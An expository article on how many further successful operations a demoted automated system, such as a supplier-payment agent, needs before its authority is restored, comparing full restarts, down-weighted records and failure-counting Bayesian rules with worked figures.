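# Restoring authority to a demoted automated system: restart from zero, discount the record, or keep the credit

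## What has to be decided when authority is restored

Many automated systems act on their own only after a period of supervised work. A company may let software prepare payments long before it lets the software send them, and a nuclear operator may run a reactor's shutdown software through thousands of simulated emergencies before relying on it. Authority is whatever a system may do without a person approving or standing by. A probation is a period of restricted or watched operation that a system must pass to get authority, and a demotion is the withdrawal of some or all of that authority after a failure. Engineers usually repair the system after a demotion, and its owner or a regulator has to decide whether to give the authority back, and on what evidence. Part of that evidence is the operating record, a count of what the system did and how often it failed, and under what conditions. The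 record now includes a failure, and the system has changed since then.

Suppose a company uses a software agent to pay its suppliers. The agent may send payments without approval once the company can be 99% confident that the agent errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Until then it sends payments on probation, and a clerk checks each one against the invoice the same day. The first 2,999 payments are correct, but the 3,000th is for the wrong amount. The company demotes the agent to drafting payments for a person to send, and engineers repair the fault. The company must now decide how many more correct payments to require before it lets the agent send payments without approval.

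The case is invented, but banks are already deciding how much of this authority to grant initially. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reported in October 2026 that several large US banks restrict outside agents, and that Bank of America's chief executive said the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account.

### What a probation measures

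A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, here one payment. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the system fails on a random demand. Nobody can observe p directly, so a probation collects a sample of demands from which to infer it.

A probability can apply even to software that does the same thing every time it gets the same input. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that the uncertainty comes from the work. A fault may cause a failure every time its triggering input arrives, but nobody knows when that input will arrive next. If the payment agent mishandles credit notes in foreign currency, its p depends on how many of those the suppliers send. So p describes the agent in a particular job, and the same agent can have a different p in another company. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability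 Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models, defining their reliability as the chance of no failure over the next n tasks drawn from a stated mix of work.

The arithmetic of a clean run is short. If the chance of an error on any payment is p, the chance of getting one payment right is 1 − p, and the chance of getting n right in a row is (1 − p)^n. Take an agent exactly at the limit, with p = 0.001. It would get through 1,000 payments without an error about 37% of the time, and through 3,000 about 5% of the time. The company wants the length of run that such an agent would complete no more than 1% of the time:

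(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

The agent needs 4,603 clean payments. In classical statistics, "99% confident" means that an agent exactly at the limit would manage this at most 1% of the time, and a worse agent even less often.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives the same figure for a reactor protection system, where a demand was a set of sensor readings that called for a shutdown. The plant's owner had offered to show the regulator 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. A table in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the rule of thumb. The number of demands needed without a failure is 4.6 divided by the target failure probability for 99% confidence, or 3 divided by it for 95%, so a target ten times stricter needs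 a run ten times longer. According to Littlewood, engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

Littlewood and Wright also do the calculation in the Bayesian way, which makes it easy to follow the effect of each payment. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for p before seeing any payments, and updates it with the evidence to get a posterior, the distribution afterwards. Their prior is uniform, meaning that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On that prior, the chance that the payment agent's p is below 0.001 is 0.1% at the start, about 95% after 2,999 clean payments and about 80% after the error on the 3,000th. Without the error, the agent would have reached 99% at 4,602 payments, one fewer than in the classical calculation. The fall to 80% doesn't take the repair into account,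 and the restart rules disagree about how much of the lost confidence the repair should restore.

The uniform prior is a convenience, and the number of clean demands required depends heavily on it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered an assessor who commits only to a few coarse statements, such as how likely p is to be below 1 in 10,000, and lets the rest of the prior take whatever shape is least favourable to the system. One of their targets was to be 99% sure of no failure in the next 46 demands. With the uniform prior, meeting that target takes 4,602 clean demands. With the worst-case priors, it takes between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the thresholds in the coarse statements. A cautious company with that target could defend a probation eight to ten times as long as the uniform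 prior requires.

### What the clean-run figure assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote partly to discourage engineers from simply putting their logged hours into the formula, which holds only under conditions that are hard to establish. Most of those conditions are doubtful for a payment agent.

Multiplying probabilities to get (1 − p)^n requires independent demands, meaning that the outcome of one payment carries no information about the outcome of the next. Reactor shutdowns come close to this, because they are far apart in time and the system can start afresh after each one. Payments don't when an agent remembers earlier invoices and works through forty from the same supplier. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) raises this problem for agents built on language models, where each step depends on the context before it. According to *Demonstrating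 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who suspects correlation, and who sees no chance that the software is completely free of faults, can eventually lose confidence as clean results accumulate. This is because a very long clean run increasingly suggests a system that just repeats its last outcome, in which case a thousand payments provide little more information than one.

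The probationary work also has to be representative of the work that follows. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never occurs in the old record but occasionally occurs in the new job, and the software fails each time. If the company gave its agent only small domestic invoices during the probation, 4,603 clean payments would be very little evidence of how it would handle large foreign ones.

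Finally, someone has to notice the failures, which is probably the weakest assumption for payments. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In the airline tests of *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), agents broke policy without causing a tool error, so an operator reading the log would have seen no sign of a failure. Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes widening an agent's autonomy skill by skill, warns that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. It recommends periodic seeded checks on reviewers. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, 4,603 apparently clean payments support 99% confidence in an error rate below 1 in 500, which is twice the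 company's limit.

### What the company knows after the failure

A restart decision can take into account the length of the record and the timing of the failure, as well as the number 3,000. Timing matters because an agent that errs on its 10th payment has shown almost nothing in its favour. Littlewood and Wright add that an early failure may be a sign of poor production practices or excessive complexity, problems that would extend well beyond the one fault found.

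The kind of failure matters too. Paying an invoice two cents short and paying a stranger each count as one error, but few companies would treat them alike. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, calls for demotion immediately after a critical error, or after a high error rate that lasts two consecutive work cycles. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that run computer networks, demotes an agent only for the category of incident where it has been failing, unless failures spike across all categories. Applied to payments, that approach might remove the agent's authority over foreign invoices but not domestic ones. The company would then need a separate count for each category, and each count would be smaller.

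The next question is the root cause, the fault or condition whose removal would have prevented the failure. The engineers may have found it, or they may have only a plausible guess. Even if they are certain of the cause, they still don't know how much it contributed to the failure probability p, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood reproduces IBM data from 1984 in which about a third of the software faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years, so removing one of them would barely change p.

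What the engineers changed is a separate matter from what they found. The engineers might correct one line that reads currency codes or replace the language model underneath the agent. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) lists the model, prompt, tools, configuration and persistent memory among the things that can change while an agent keeps its name and credentials. He argues that identity alone is not enough to presume that earlier authority survives such a change. Repairs can also do harm, and Littlewood points out that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit and that the record from before the fix contains no information about it.

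The last input is how the company will gather new evidence. At 50 payments a working day, 4,603 payments take more than four months. Probation is much safer if a person approves every payment before it goes out, but the company has to count the errors the person catches as the agent's failures. Otherwise the new record measures the agent and the approver together, and the approver will no longer be checking payments once the agent has its authority back.

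### The possible restart rules

There are three familiar answers to the question of what the first 3,000 payments should count for, and a fourth that people often miss.

- A full restart discards the whole record, good and bad, and the agent must pass the original probation again, which means about 4,600 clean payments.
- Down-weighting keeps the record but counts each earlier payment as less than one payment of new evidence, so that the number owed depends on the discount.
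- Crediting the record once the root cause is fixed puts the failure down to a fault that no longer exists and keeps the clean payments at full value, which leaves about 1,600 to go.
- Keeping the record and counting the failure against the system gives the agent credit for its clean payments but none for the repair, and it then owes about 3,600 more, or about 6,200 if the company had set the 46-payment prediction requirement as its target.

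Some current schemes for AI agents amount to a full restart. In Weber and Taneja's design, a demoted skill has to meet the same promotion test again, with a new human authorisation. A restart discards the record of the failure as well as the earlier successes, and losing the record of the failure can work in the system's favour. People overlook the fourth rule because discarding the record looks like the strictest option. The regulator in the reactor case thought it was, since a restart gives no credit for anything that went well before the failure.

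### Reliability and punishment

Describing clean payments as "owed" makes a new probation sound like a punishment, and the technical literature sometimes encourages this. Littlewood and Wright write that a system whose test ends in failure should be "penalised" with a more stringent one, but they mean only that more favourable evidence is needed to outweigh the unfavourable evidence about p. Whether anybody should be punished for the mistaken payment is a separate question that requires different evidence, such as how much harm the error did and whether the owner had ignored warnings.

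It makes no sense to punish the agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that current US law cannot hold an agent legally responsible, and Shajari observes that agents do not respond to career incentives or face penalties as human decision makers do. A long probation does cost the owner money, but using it as a fine would tie its length to the owner's blame, which is a poor guide to p. An agent may err on 1 payment in 200 even though its owner is careful, or now work perfectly well even though its owner is negligent.

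The two questions overlap when an owner has hidden failures. Concealment may deserve a penalty in its own right, and it also makes the record unreliable, because the owner chose which payments to call clean. Otherwise the questions can be answered separately. IBTimes UK described responsibility for an agent's unintended payment as still unresolved, with Bank of America working on protocols to decide which party is liable, but a company can work out how many more payments it needs to see before that is settled.

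## Starting again from zero, or counting the failure

Under a full restart, the repaired agent must pass the original probation again. Littlewood and Wright's 1997 paper is largely a reply to the reactor regulator, who considered this rule the cautious choice.

### The case for a full restart

Littlewood and Wright explain that the regulator would not license a reactor protection system with a known fault, however good its statistics were. In principle, the owner could leave a fault alone and keep testing. After 6,636 demands with a single failure, the classical calculation would still give 99% confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 1,000, but the regulator would still insist on a repair. It would then accept only the run of correct responses since the last repair as favourable evidence from testing.

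The main reason to ignore the earlier record is that the repair may introduce a new fault. Suppose the engineers correct the line of code that reads currency codes and, in doing so, disable the agent's check for duplicate invoices. The 2,999 correct payments came from a program that still had the check, so they are no evidence of how often the repaired agent will pay the same invoice twice. On this view, the repaired agent is a new system, and the company should assume it knows no more about this system than it knew about the original on the first day.

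A restart is also easy to administer. The company can write the number of payments into its policy before anything goes wrong, and nobody has to estimate how much good a repair did. This might appeal to people who distrust statistical claims about software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that many practising engineers are suspicious of using techniques for random hardware failures to predict software failures. But a restart still relies on statistics, because the length of the original probation comes from the same formula and assumptions as the alternatives.

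Littlewood and Wright share the worry about bad repairs, but they dispute that a restart is conservative, since it discards the evidence against the system along with the evidence for it. They argue that the first failure would be informative even if the owner scrapped the failed system and built another. It might mean that the development team was not very competent, or that the problem was harder than anyone had thought, and either would be a reason to expect less of the second system. A repaired system has far more in common with its predecessor than a rebuilt one does, so treating it as completely unknown is generous when the predecessor did badly.

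### How the failure enters the calculation

Littlewood and Wright replace the single fixed test with a series of tests. Before the first one, the assessor works out how many demands the system must handle without failing. If the system fails before reaching that number, the engineers repair it and the assessor works out a new number from the whole record, including the failure. If it fails again, the assessor repeats the calculation with two failures.

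The calculation uses the Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its density at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Raising a moves the distribution towards 1, and raising b moves it towards 0. When both equal 1, the density is flat, which gives the uniform prior.

The Beta distribution is convenient because it turns Bayesian updating into addition. The chance of a particular record with r failures in n demands is p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r). To update the prior, the assessor multiplies it by this chance and rescales so that the total probability is 1. The result is another Beta density, with the number of failures, r, added to a and the number of successes, n − r, added to b.

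For the payment agent, the distribution changes as follows:

- Before the probation, it is Beta(1, 1).
- After 2,999 correct payments, it is Beta(1, 3000).
- After the error on the 3,000th payment, it is Beta(2, 3000).
- After k more correct payments, it is Beta(2, 3000 + k).

The company wants the smallest k that puts at least 99% of the distribution below 0.001. If the record is clean for n demands, the share above 0.001 is 0.999^(n + 1), which first drops to 1% at n = 4,602. If the record has one failure in a total of N demands, the share above 0.001 is

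0.999^N × (1 + 0.001N)

The term in brackets accounts for the failure. At N = 3,000 it equals 4 and the whole expression is about 0.20, so the company's confidence was 80% immediately after the error. The expression first drops to 1% at N = 6,635, compared with 4,602 demands if there had been no failure.

This total is the same wherever in the record the failure falls, so the number of clean demands still needed is 6,635 minus the number of demands already run. A system that fails on its first demand needs another 6,634. A failure on demand 1,000 leaves 5,635, and a failure on demand 2,033 leaves 4,602, the same number a full restart would require. A system that fails on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, needs only 2,033 more.

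A full restart is therefore lenient towards a system that fails before demand 2,033, because it erases a failure that the earlier successes don't make up for. It is strict towards a system that fails after that point, because the successes it erases outweigh the failure.

Each later failure raises the required total in the same way, and with two failures it is 8,402 demands. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the first failure comes on demand 1,200, which leaves 5,435 more. (This figure is from the paper's table; the text has 5,335.) The repaired system fails again after another 2,500 demands, or 3,700 in all, so it then needs 4,702 more.

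The order of the demands can matter when testers run them in batches. The reactor's testers drew their simulated emergencies at random but, for convenience, ran all the pipe breaks of one type together. The position of the first failure then depends on the sorting, so Littlewood and Wright say the testers must finish the whole set before counting the failures. A company that tests its repaired agent on stored invoices, sorted by supplier, would have to do the same. If the agent made one error anywhere in a set of 4,602 invoices, the next set would contain 2,033.

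### Requiring a run without failures

So far the company's target has been 99% confidence that p is below 0.001. Littlewood and Wright think a confidence bound like this is the wrong kind of target for a safety-critical system. The owner of a reactor wants to know how likely the protection system is to get through, say, the next year without failing, and a bound on p doesn't provide that. People tend to read "99% sure that p is below 0.001" as if p were 0.001. But the remaining 1% of probability could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1, and the bound doesn't show how much it adds to the risk.

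They prefer a prediction requirement, which sets a target for the chance of no failure over a stated number of future demands. To compare the two fairly, they looked for a prediction requirement that a system would also meet after 4,602 clean demands. The closest match was 99% confidence of no failure in the next 46 demands, which is nearly a day's work for the payment agent at 50 payments a day.

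With the uniform prior, the chance that the next 46 demands are clean, after n clean demands, is

(n + 1) / (n + 47)

At n = 4,602 this is 99.01%. After one failure in a total of N demands, the chance becomes a product of two fractions of almost the same size:

N / (N + 46) × (N + 1) / (N + 47)

For the product to reach 99%, each fraction has to be about 99.5%, which takes roughly twice as many demands (exactly 9,229 in total). Each further failure adds another fraction to the product and about 4,627 demands to the total.

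The totals below come from Littlewood and Wright's tables and include the failed demands.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 | Total demands for 99% confidence in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |
| 5 | 13,104 | 27,734 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 |

Even a system that fails on the last demand of its first test has 4,627 demands to go under the prediction requirement, slightly more than it faced at the start. Littlewood and Wright prove that, with the uniform prior, each test is longer than the one before if the target covers more than one future demand. They consider this a major advantage because they think the next test should always reflect the bad news of a failure.

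The two requirements diverge because a failure changes the shape of the distribution for p. After 4,602 clean payments, the values of p closest to zero are the most probable, and the expected error rate is about 1 in 4,600. After 6,635 payments with one error, the company is just as confident that p is below 0.001, but the error has made values very close to zero unlikely and raised the expected error rate to about 1 in 3,300. An agent restored at that point would have a 98.6% chance of getting all of the next 46 payments right, compared with 99.0% for an agent that had passed its first test.

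The prediction requirement is also much stricter than it first appears. A system with p exactly 0.001 gets through 46 demands only about 95.5% of the time, and reaching 99% requires p of about 1 in 4,600. An agent that errs on 1 payment in 2,000 is twice as good as the company's original limit, yet it has only a 10% chance of passing the first test. After that, it falls further behind on average with every error, because each error adds about 4,627 payments to the total and errors come about every 2,000 payments. Under the confidence-bound requirement it would eventually pass, since the second failure adds 1,767 demands and the ninth only 1,381. A company should choose the prediction requirement only if it needs that level of reliability. If 1 error in 1,000 is acceptable, the prediction requirement will keep adequate agents on probation for years.

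A failure raises the required total slightly more when the forecast is longer. Littlewood and Wright also tried targets of about 90% confidence in the next 500 demands and about 82% in the next 1,000. Both again start at 4,602, and one failure raises the totals to 9,450 and 9,681 respectively.

For systems that work continuously, the assessor counts hours. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the results are almost identical. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once per 1,000 hours takes 4,605 hours without a failure, or 6,638 hours in total with one failure. Being 99% sure that the system will run for the next 46.5 hours without a failure takes 9,234 hours in total with one failure.

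### What the payment agent has to do

The agent failed on its 3,000th payment, so the figures for the second probation are easy to work out:

- A full restart requires 4,602 more correct payments, or about 92 working days at 50 a day.
- The confidence-bound requirement leaves 3,635 to go, or about 73 working days.
- The prediction requirement leaves 6,229 to go, or about 125 working days.

Under the confidence-bound requirement the company originally set, a full restart takes 967 more payments than the evidence justifies. If the company had instead required 99% confidence in the next 46 payments, a restart would be 1,627 payments too short. The restart figure is right for an agent the company knows nothing about, but the company has watched this one make 3,000 payments, so the figure isn't a reasonable compromise even though it lies between the other two.

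A second error separates the rules further. Suppose the repaired agent errs on the 1,000th payment of its new probation, giving it two errors in 4,000 payments. A full restart again requires 4,602 more payments, as if neither error had happened. The confidence-bound requirement calls for 4,402 more, and the prediction requirement 9,855 more.

### Retrying until the system passes

A full restart has another weakness that appears only when the owner uses it repeatedly. If the company restarts the probation after every failure, an agent exactly at the limit of 1 error in 1,000 gets a fresh 1% chance of passing each time. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is

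1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Littlewood and Wright point out that even a system that nobody ever repairs will eventually pass this way. Its final record is then a clean run of 4,602, and under the rule, the company must ignore the 99 or so earlier failures.

How much the retry problem matters depends on how long an attempt takes. An agent at the limit makes about 990 payments per attempt on average, so 100 attempts at 50 payments a day would take roughly eight years. A company that tests on stored or simulated invoices could run them much faster. The problem also mainly affects systems near the limit, since an agent that errs on 1 payment in 500 passes only about 1 attempt in 10,000.

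Counting the failures makes a retry less likely to succeed. Suppose the agent is again at the limit and the repairs make no difference. Its chance of failing the first test and then passing the second is about 1% under a full restart, 0.6% under the confidence-bound requirement, and 0.045% under the prediction requirement. The last figure is so low because the agent would have to run without another failure until demand 9,229. Further attempts add almost nothing under the prediction requirement, so the agent's chance of ever passing stays close to its initial 1%.

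The drawback is that a series of tests under these rules may never end. Littlewood and Wright accept this, since some systems never become good enough. They describe the process as a competition between the latest clean run and the accumulating failures.

Owners have an incentive to prefer a restart. In *An optimal statistical testing policy for software reliability demonstration of safety-critical systems*, Tal, Bendell and McCollin show how large this incentive can be when there is a deadline. In their example, the owner has 5,000 hours to show 99.9% reliability over one-hour missions with 95% confidence. A test with no failures takes about 3,000 hours, and a test that allows one failure takes about 4,750. The software fails about once in 3,000 hours. After a first failure, the owner can keep testing the same version towards 4,750 hours, or take 600 hours to repair it and then begin a new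 3,000-hour test.

With 3,600 hours left, the chance of success is 36.8% if the owner repairs the software and restarts, and 32.7% if the owner carries on. A restart remains the better choice in this example whenever there is enough time for one. But Tal and colleagues assume that the failure rate stays the same from version to version, so the repair in their model doesn't make the software more reliable. The owner's better odds come entirely from removing the failure from the count.

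### Less favourable priors

All of these figures for the payment agent, and the result that every failure lengthens the next test, depend on the uniform prior. The 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad uses worst-case priors and also covers records that contain failures. For the 46-demand target, one failure raises the total from about 39,000–47,000 demands to 52,320–62,567, depending on the assessor's coarse statements.

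Although these totals are much higher, a late failure can add relatively less testing. When the clean test takes 46,861 demands, one failure adds only 5,459. A system that failed on the last demand would have 5,459 to go, while a full restart under the same assumptions would require another 46,861. Most of the original test is needed to overcome a very pessimistic starting point, and one failure doesn't undo that progress. For this assessor, a restart is stricter than counting the failure if the system fails after demand 5,459. With the other two sets of statements in their table, a restart becomes stricter after demands 20,063 and 22,127. Littlewood and Wright's proof is sound, but an assessor who rejects the uniform prior cannot rely on it.

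A very coarse set of statements makes recovery impossible. Suppose the assessor gives only the probabilities that p is below 1 in a million and below 1 in 4,000. After a failure, the least favourable reading is that p was either exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out, or no better than 1 in 4,000. A system with p at 1 in 4,000 has only a 98.9% chance of getting through 46 demands, so no clean run, however long, can make the assessor 99% sure that the system will get through them.

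### When the log leaves out the type of failure

The record may also lack details about the failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that checks each manoeuvre an automated vehicle plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). They ask how many clean decisions the monitor needs after its first failure, and whether the answer changes when the log doesn't record which type of failure it was.

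Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a development target of about 1 error in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then runs without a failure until the assessor is 95% confident that its error rate is below a certain limit. The next decision is wrong, and the assessor's confidence drops. As in the 2025 paper, the assessor uses the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs. The resulting confidence has the form

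aG / (aG + (1 − a)B)

Here a is the initial 90%. G is the lowest probability of the observed log among monitors that meet the target, and B is the highest among monitors above the error limit.

The type of failure makes no difference while the record is clean, but it can matter enormously once a failure occurs. The assessor has assumed only that each type of failure has a probability of at least 1 in 10^15. In the least favourable case, a good monitor produces false negatives at that rate, and almost all of its rare errors are false positives. A single false negative in the log is then very strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the log records only "a failure", the assessor cannot draw that conclusion, because a good monitor could have produced a false positive.

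In their example, the monitor fails after about 9 × 10^11 clean decisions. If the error type is not recorded, it needs roughly 10^10 more to restore the 95%, which is about 1% of the original run. If the type is recorded, it needs about 10^13, more than ten times the original run. Suppose instead that the assessor can set a minimum only for the total error rate and not for each type. A good monitor might then never produce false negatives, so a single one reduces the assessor's worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of clean decisions restores it.

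This result means that a cautious method doesn't make up for a poor log, because an operator who recorded less would get authority back sooner. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types should do the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest confidence. There are two combinations with one failure and three with two failures.

The size of the gap may not be typical, because Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative and the gap depends on the least favourable prior. If the assessor used a prior that was uniform over all combinations of the two error rates, the type of failure would not affect the estimate of the total. Still, the type is easy to record at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct later. The payment agent can fail by sending a payment it should have held or by holding one it should have sent,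 and a log entry that reads "error on payment 3,000" doesn't distinguish between them.

### What the calculation leaves out

Salako and Muhammad restrict their 2026 results to periods between significant software updates, and many repairs are significant updates. Littlewood and Wright apply their method across a repair, but only by assuming that p is the same before and after it.

This assumption gives the system no credit for the fault the engineers removed. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that this is pessimistic, but argue that even a repair that certainly worked may have removed only a very small part of p. The assumption also covers a repair that fails, which would leave p unchanged. They think a failed repair is unlikely to go unnoticed, because engineers normally rerun earlier test cases after a change.

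More seriously, the model leaves out repairs that do harm. Littlewood and Wright concede that it is not conservative enough here, and they expect that a model with harmful repairs would require more testing. They found such a model difficult to build and left it for others. Harmful repairs were the original argument for a full restart, so their reply only partly answers the regulator. It shows that a restart is too lenient after an early failure, but not that the regulator was wrong to distrust evidence from before the repair.

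To compare the protection each rule gives, suppose the repair went wrong and left the payment agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, however good it was before. Only payments made since the repair can reveal this. The damaged agent would complete 3,635 correct payments in a row about 2.6% of the time, 4,602 about 1% of the time and 6,229 about 0.2% of the time. If the original failure had come on payment 4,602, the confidence-bound requirement would leave only 2,033 payments, and the damaged agent would complete those without an error about 13% of the time.

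A company that uses the confidence-bound requirement and can't rule out a harmful repair should therefore also set a minimum, such as 4,602 correct payments since the repair, and require more whenever the full record does. The payment agent would then need 4,602, the same as after a full restart, but an agent that failed on its 10th payment would need 6,625. With the uniform prior, the prediction requirement satisfies this minimum automatically, because each test after a failure is longer than the original. Littlewood and Wright recommend the prediction requirement until someone has modelled harmful repairs. The minimum is burdensome when the repair is a one-line correction that engineers can check completely, because the company must run a full probation to guard against damage that it has good reason to think didn't happen.

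## Giving the earlier record less weight

A company may think that its agent's first 3,000 payments are some evidence of reliability, but weaker evidence than 3,000 new ones. It can down-weight the old record by choosing a weight, w, between 0 and 1 and multiplying the old counts by it before adding the new counts. An old record of s successes and f failures then enters the calculation as w × s successes and w × f failures. A weight of 0 is a full restart, while a weight of 1 keeps the whole record and counts the failure against the system.

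### The power prior

Statisticians developed the standard version of this method for problems such as clinical trials, where a new study often resembles an earlier one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, build a prior from the old data and a single number that expresses how uncertain the analyst is about those data. The number is an exponent. The analyst takes the likelihood, which is the chance of the old data for each possible value of the unknown quantity, and raises it to the power w. For a record of payments this gives

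(p^f × (1 − p)^s)^w = p^(wf) × (1 − p)^(ws)

so the exponent ends up multiplying both counts. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains the upper limit of 1: it rarely makes sense to give old data more weight than new data.

With a uniform prior, the distribution for p after k further correct payments is Beta(1 + wf, 1 + ws + k). When errors are rare, a gamma distribution approximates this closely and is easier to use with fractions of a failure. *An Adaptive Information Borrowing Platform Design for Testing Drug Candidates of COVID-19* uses a gamma distribution for the rate of events among patients, and multiplies both the old event count and the old observation time by the weight.

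At w = 0.5, the payment agent's record counts as half a failure in 1,500 payments. With half a failure on the record, the company needs about 5,672 payments in total to be 99% confident that p is below 0.001. The old record provides 1,500 of them, so the agent must complete about 4,170 more.

### What an even discount forgives

That figure lies between the 4,602 payments of a full restart and the 3,635 that remain if the company counts everything, but only because the discount also counts the one error as half an error. If the company counts the successes at half weight and the failure in full, the required total rises to 6,638. The old record supplies only 1,500 of those, so the agent must still complete about 5,140, more than after a full restart.

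The table shows how many more correct payments the agent must make at different weights. The gamma approximation gives figures about three payments higher than the exact ones.

| Weight | Discount on successes and failure | Discount on successes only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,605 | 6,638 |
| 0.25 | 4,406 | 5,888 |
| 0.5 | 4,172 | 5,138 |
| 0.75 | 3,915 | 4,388 |
| 1 | 3,638 | 3,638 |

Under an even discount, moving the weight from 1 to 0 adds 967 payments. Keeping the weight at 0.5 but counting the failure in full adds 966. Choosing between weights of 0.4 and 0.6 makes a difference of roughly 200 payments, or four working days, so a company that argues over it may be overlooking the much larger choice of whether to discount the failure at all. The exact weight becomes important once the failure counts in full, because each 0.1 cut from the weight on successes then adds 300 payments. Below a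 weight of about 0.68, counting the failure in full is stricter than a full restart.

An even discount helps systems with bad records most. An agent that failed on its 10th payment must make 6,628 more payments at full weight but only about 5,670 at half weight. The payment agent also benefits if the company has set the 46-payment prediction requirement. It must then make 6,229 more payments at full weight, about 5,420 at half weight and 4,602 at zero.

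The leniency grows if the company halves the whole record after every failure. Past failures then count as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which never add up to one. The agent would therefore never need a total of more than 6,638, whereas nine failures at full weight would require 18,778. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) describes an informal version of this mistake, in which people argue that a system is safe because it has never failed and then use that argument to ignore its failures.

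### Forgetting factors and rolling windows

A power prior applies one weight to everything before a certain date, but a seller in an online marketplace can become less honest at any time. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) rates traders by adding up positive and negative feedback and using the totals as the parameters of a Beta distribution. Each time new feedback arrives, the system multiplies both old totals by a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1, and then adds the new feedback. With λ = 1, old feedback keeps its full weight, and with λ = 0, only the latest rating counts. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the plain Beta model assumes that a trader's chance of behaving well never changes.

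A forgetting factor also limits how much evidence a system can accumulate. The weights on past demands are 1, λ, λ², and so on, and add up to at most 1 / (1 − λ). With λ = 0.999 and one update per payment, an endless clean run counts as only 1,000 payments. The company's confidence that p is below 0.001 would level off at about 63%, so the agent could never pass. With λ = 0.9999, the limit is 10,000 payments. The agent could pass, but its first probation would take about 6,200 clean payments instead of 4,602.

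A rolling window counts the latest demands in full and ignores everything older. Aviation regulators use rolling averages of this kind for engine shutdowns. Windows are easy to explain, but they give odd results when failures are rare. Suppose the company looks only at the last 5,000 payments. While the window contains an error, the company's confidence can't exceed 96%. On the 5,000th correct payment after the error, the error drops out and confidence jumps to 99.3%, although that payment was no more informative than the one before. Any window between 4,602 and 6,634 payments works this way, so it is in effect a full restart with a probation as long as the window.

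There is also a statistical argument against throwing away part of a record. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, compares discounting all of an old dataset with keeping a smaller sample of it at full weight. Discounting gives better predictions for the same effective amount of data, because the discarded observations would have helped to estimate the old rate. For example, if the company kept a random half of the payment agent's record, it would have an even chance of losing the only error.

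Reznik also finds that the weight on old data should not shrink as new data arrive, because the new observations already dilute the old ones and shrinking the weight would count that effect twice. This holds when the old and new systems differ by a fixed amount. If the new system keeps changing, Reznik accepts that gradual forgetting has a role. A repair is a single change on a known date, so one weight for everything before it is more suitable. A forgetting factor is better for an agent whose memory or suppliers change every week.

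### What could justify a particular weight

Reznik derives a formula for the best weight when the aim is to predict new results. For outcomes that are either success or failure, it is

w = 1 / (1 + 2ND)

Here N is the size of the old record, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the old and new failure probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. If the repair halved the payment agent's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, D would be about 0.00019 and the best weight about 0.46. The best weight would be about 0.11 if the repair cut the rate to 1 in 10,000, and about 0.35 if it doubled the rate to 1 in 500. A change in either direction makes the old record less relevant.

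These figures are only illustrative. Reznik's numerical checks use success rates between 20% and 50%, and his approximations are less reliable when the record contains a single failure. The company also doesn't know D, because calculating it requires the repaired agent's error rate, which the probation is meant to measure. Reznik notes that a rough guess is good enough for prediction, because doubling the best weight reduces accuracy very little. A rough guess works less well for a restart decision, because the company has to set a specific number of payments.

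The formula shows why a fixed percentage is a poor rule for long records. If the old and new systems differ at all, the old record can count for only a limited number of payments, however long it is. In the example where the repair halves the error rate, that limit is about 2,600. A company that gave half weight to a record of 12,000 payments with one error would credit the agent with 6,000, enough to restore its authority without any payments since the repair. A policy should therefore limit the number of payments credited as well as the percentage.

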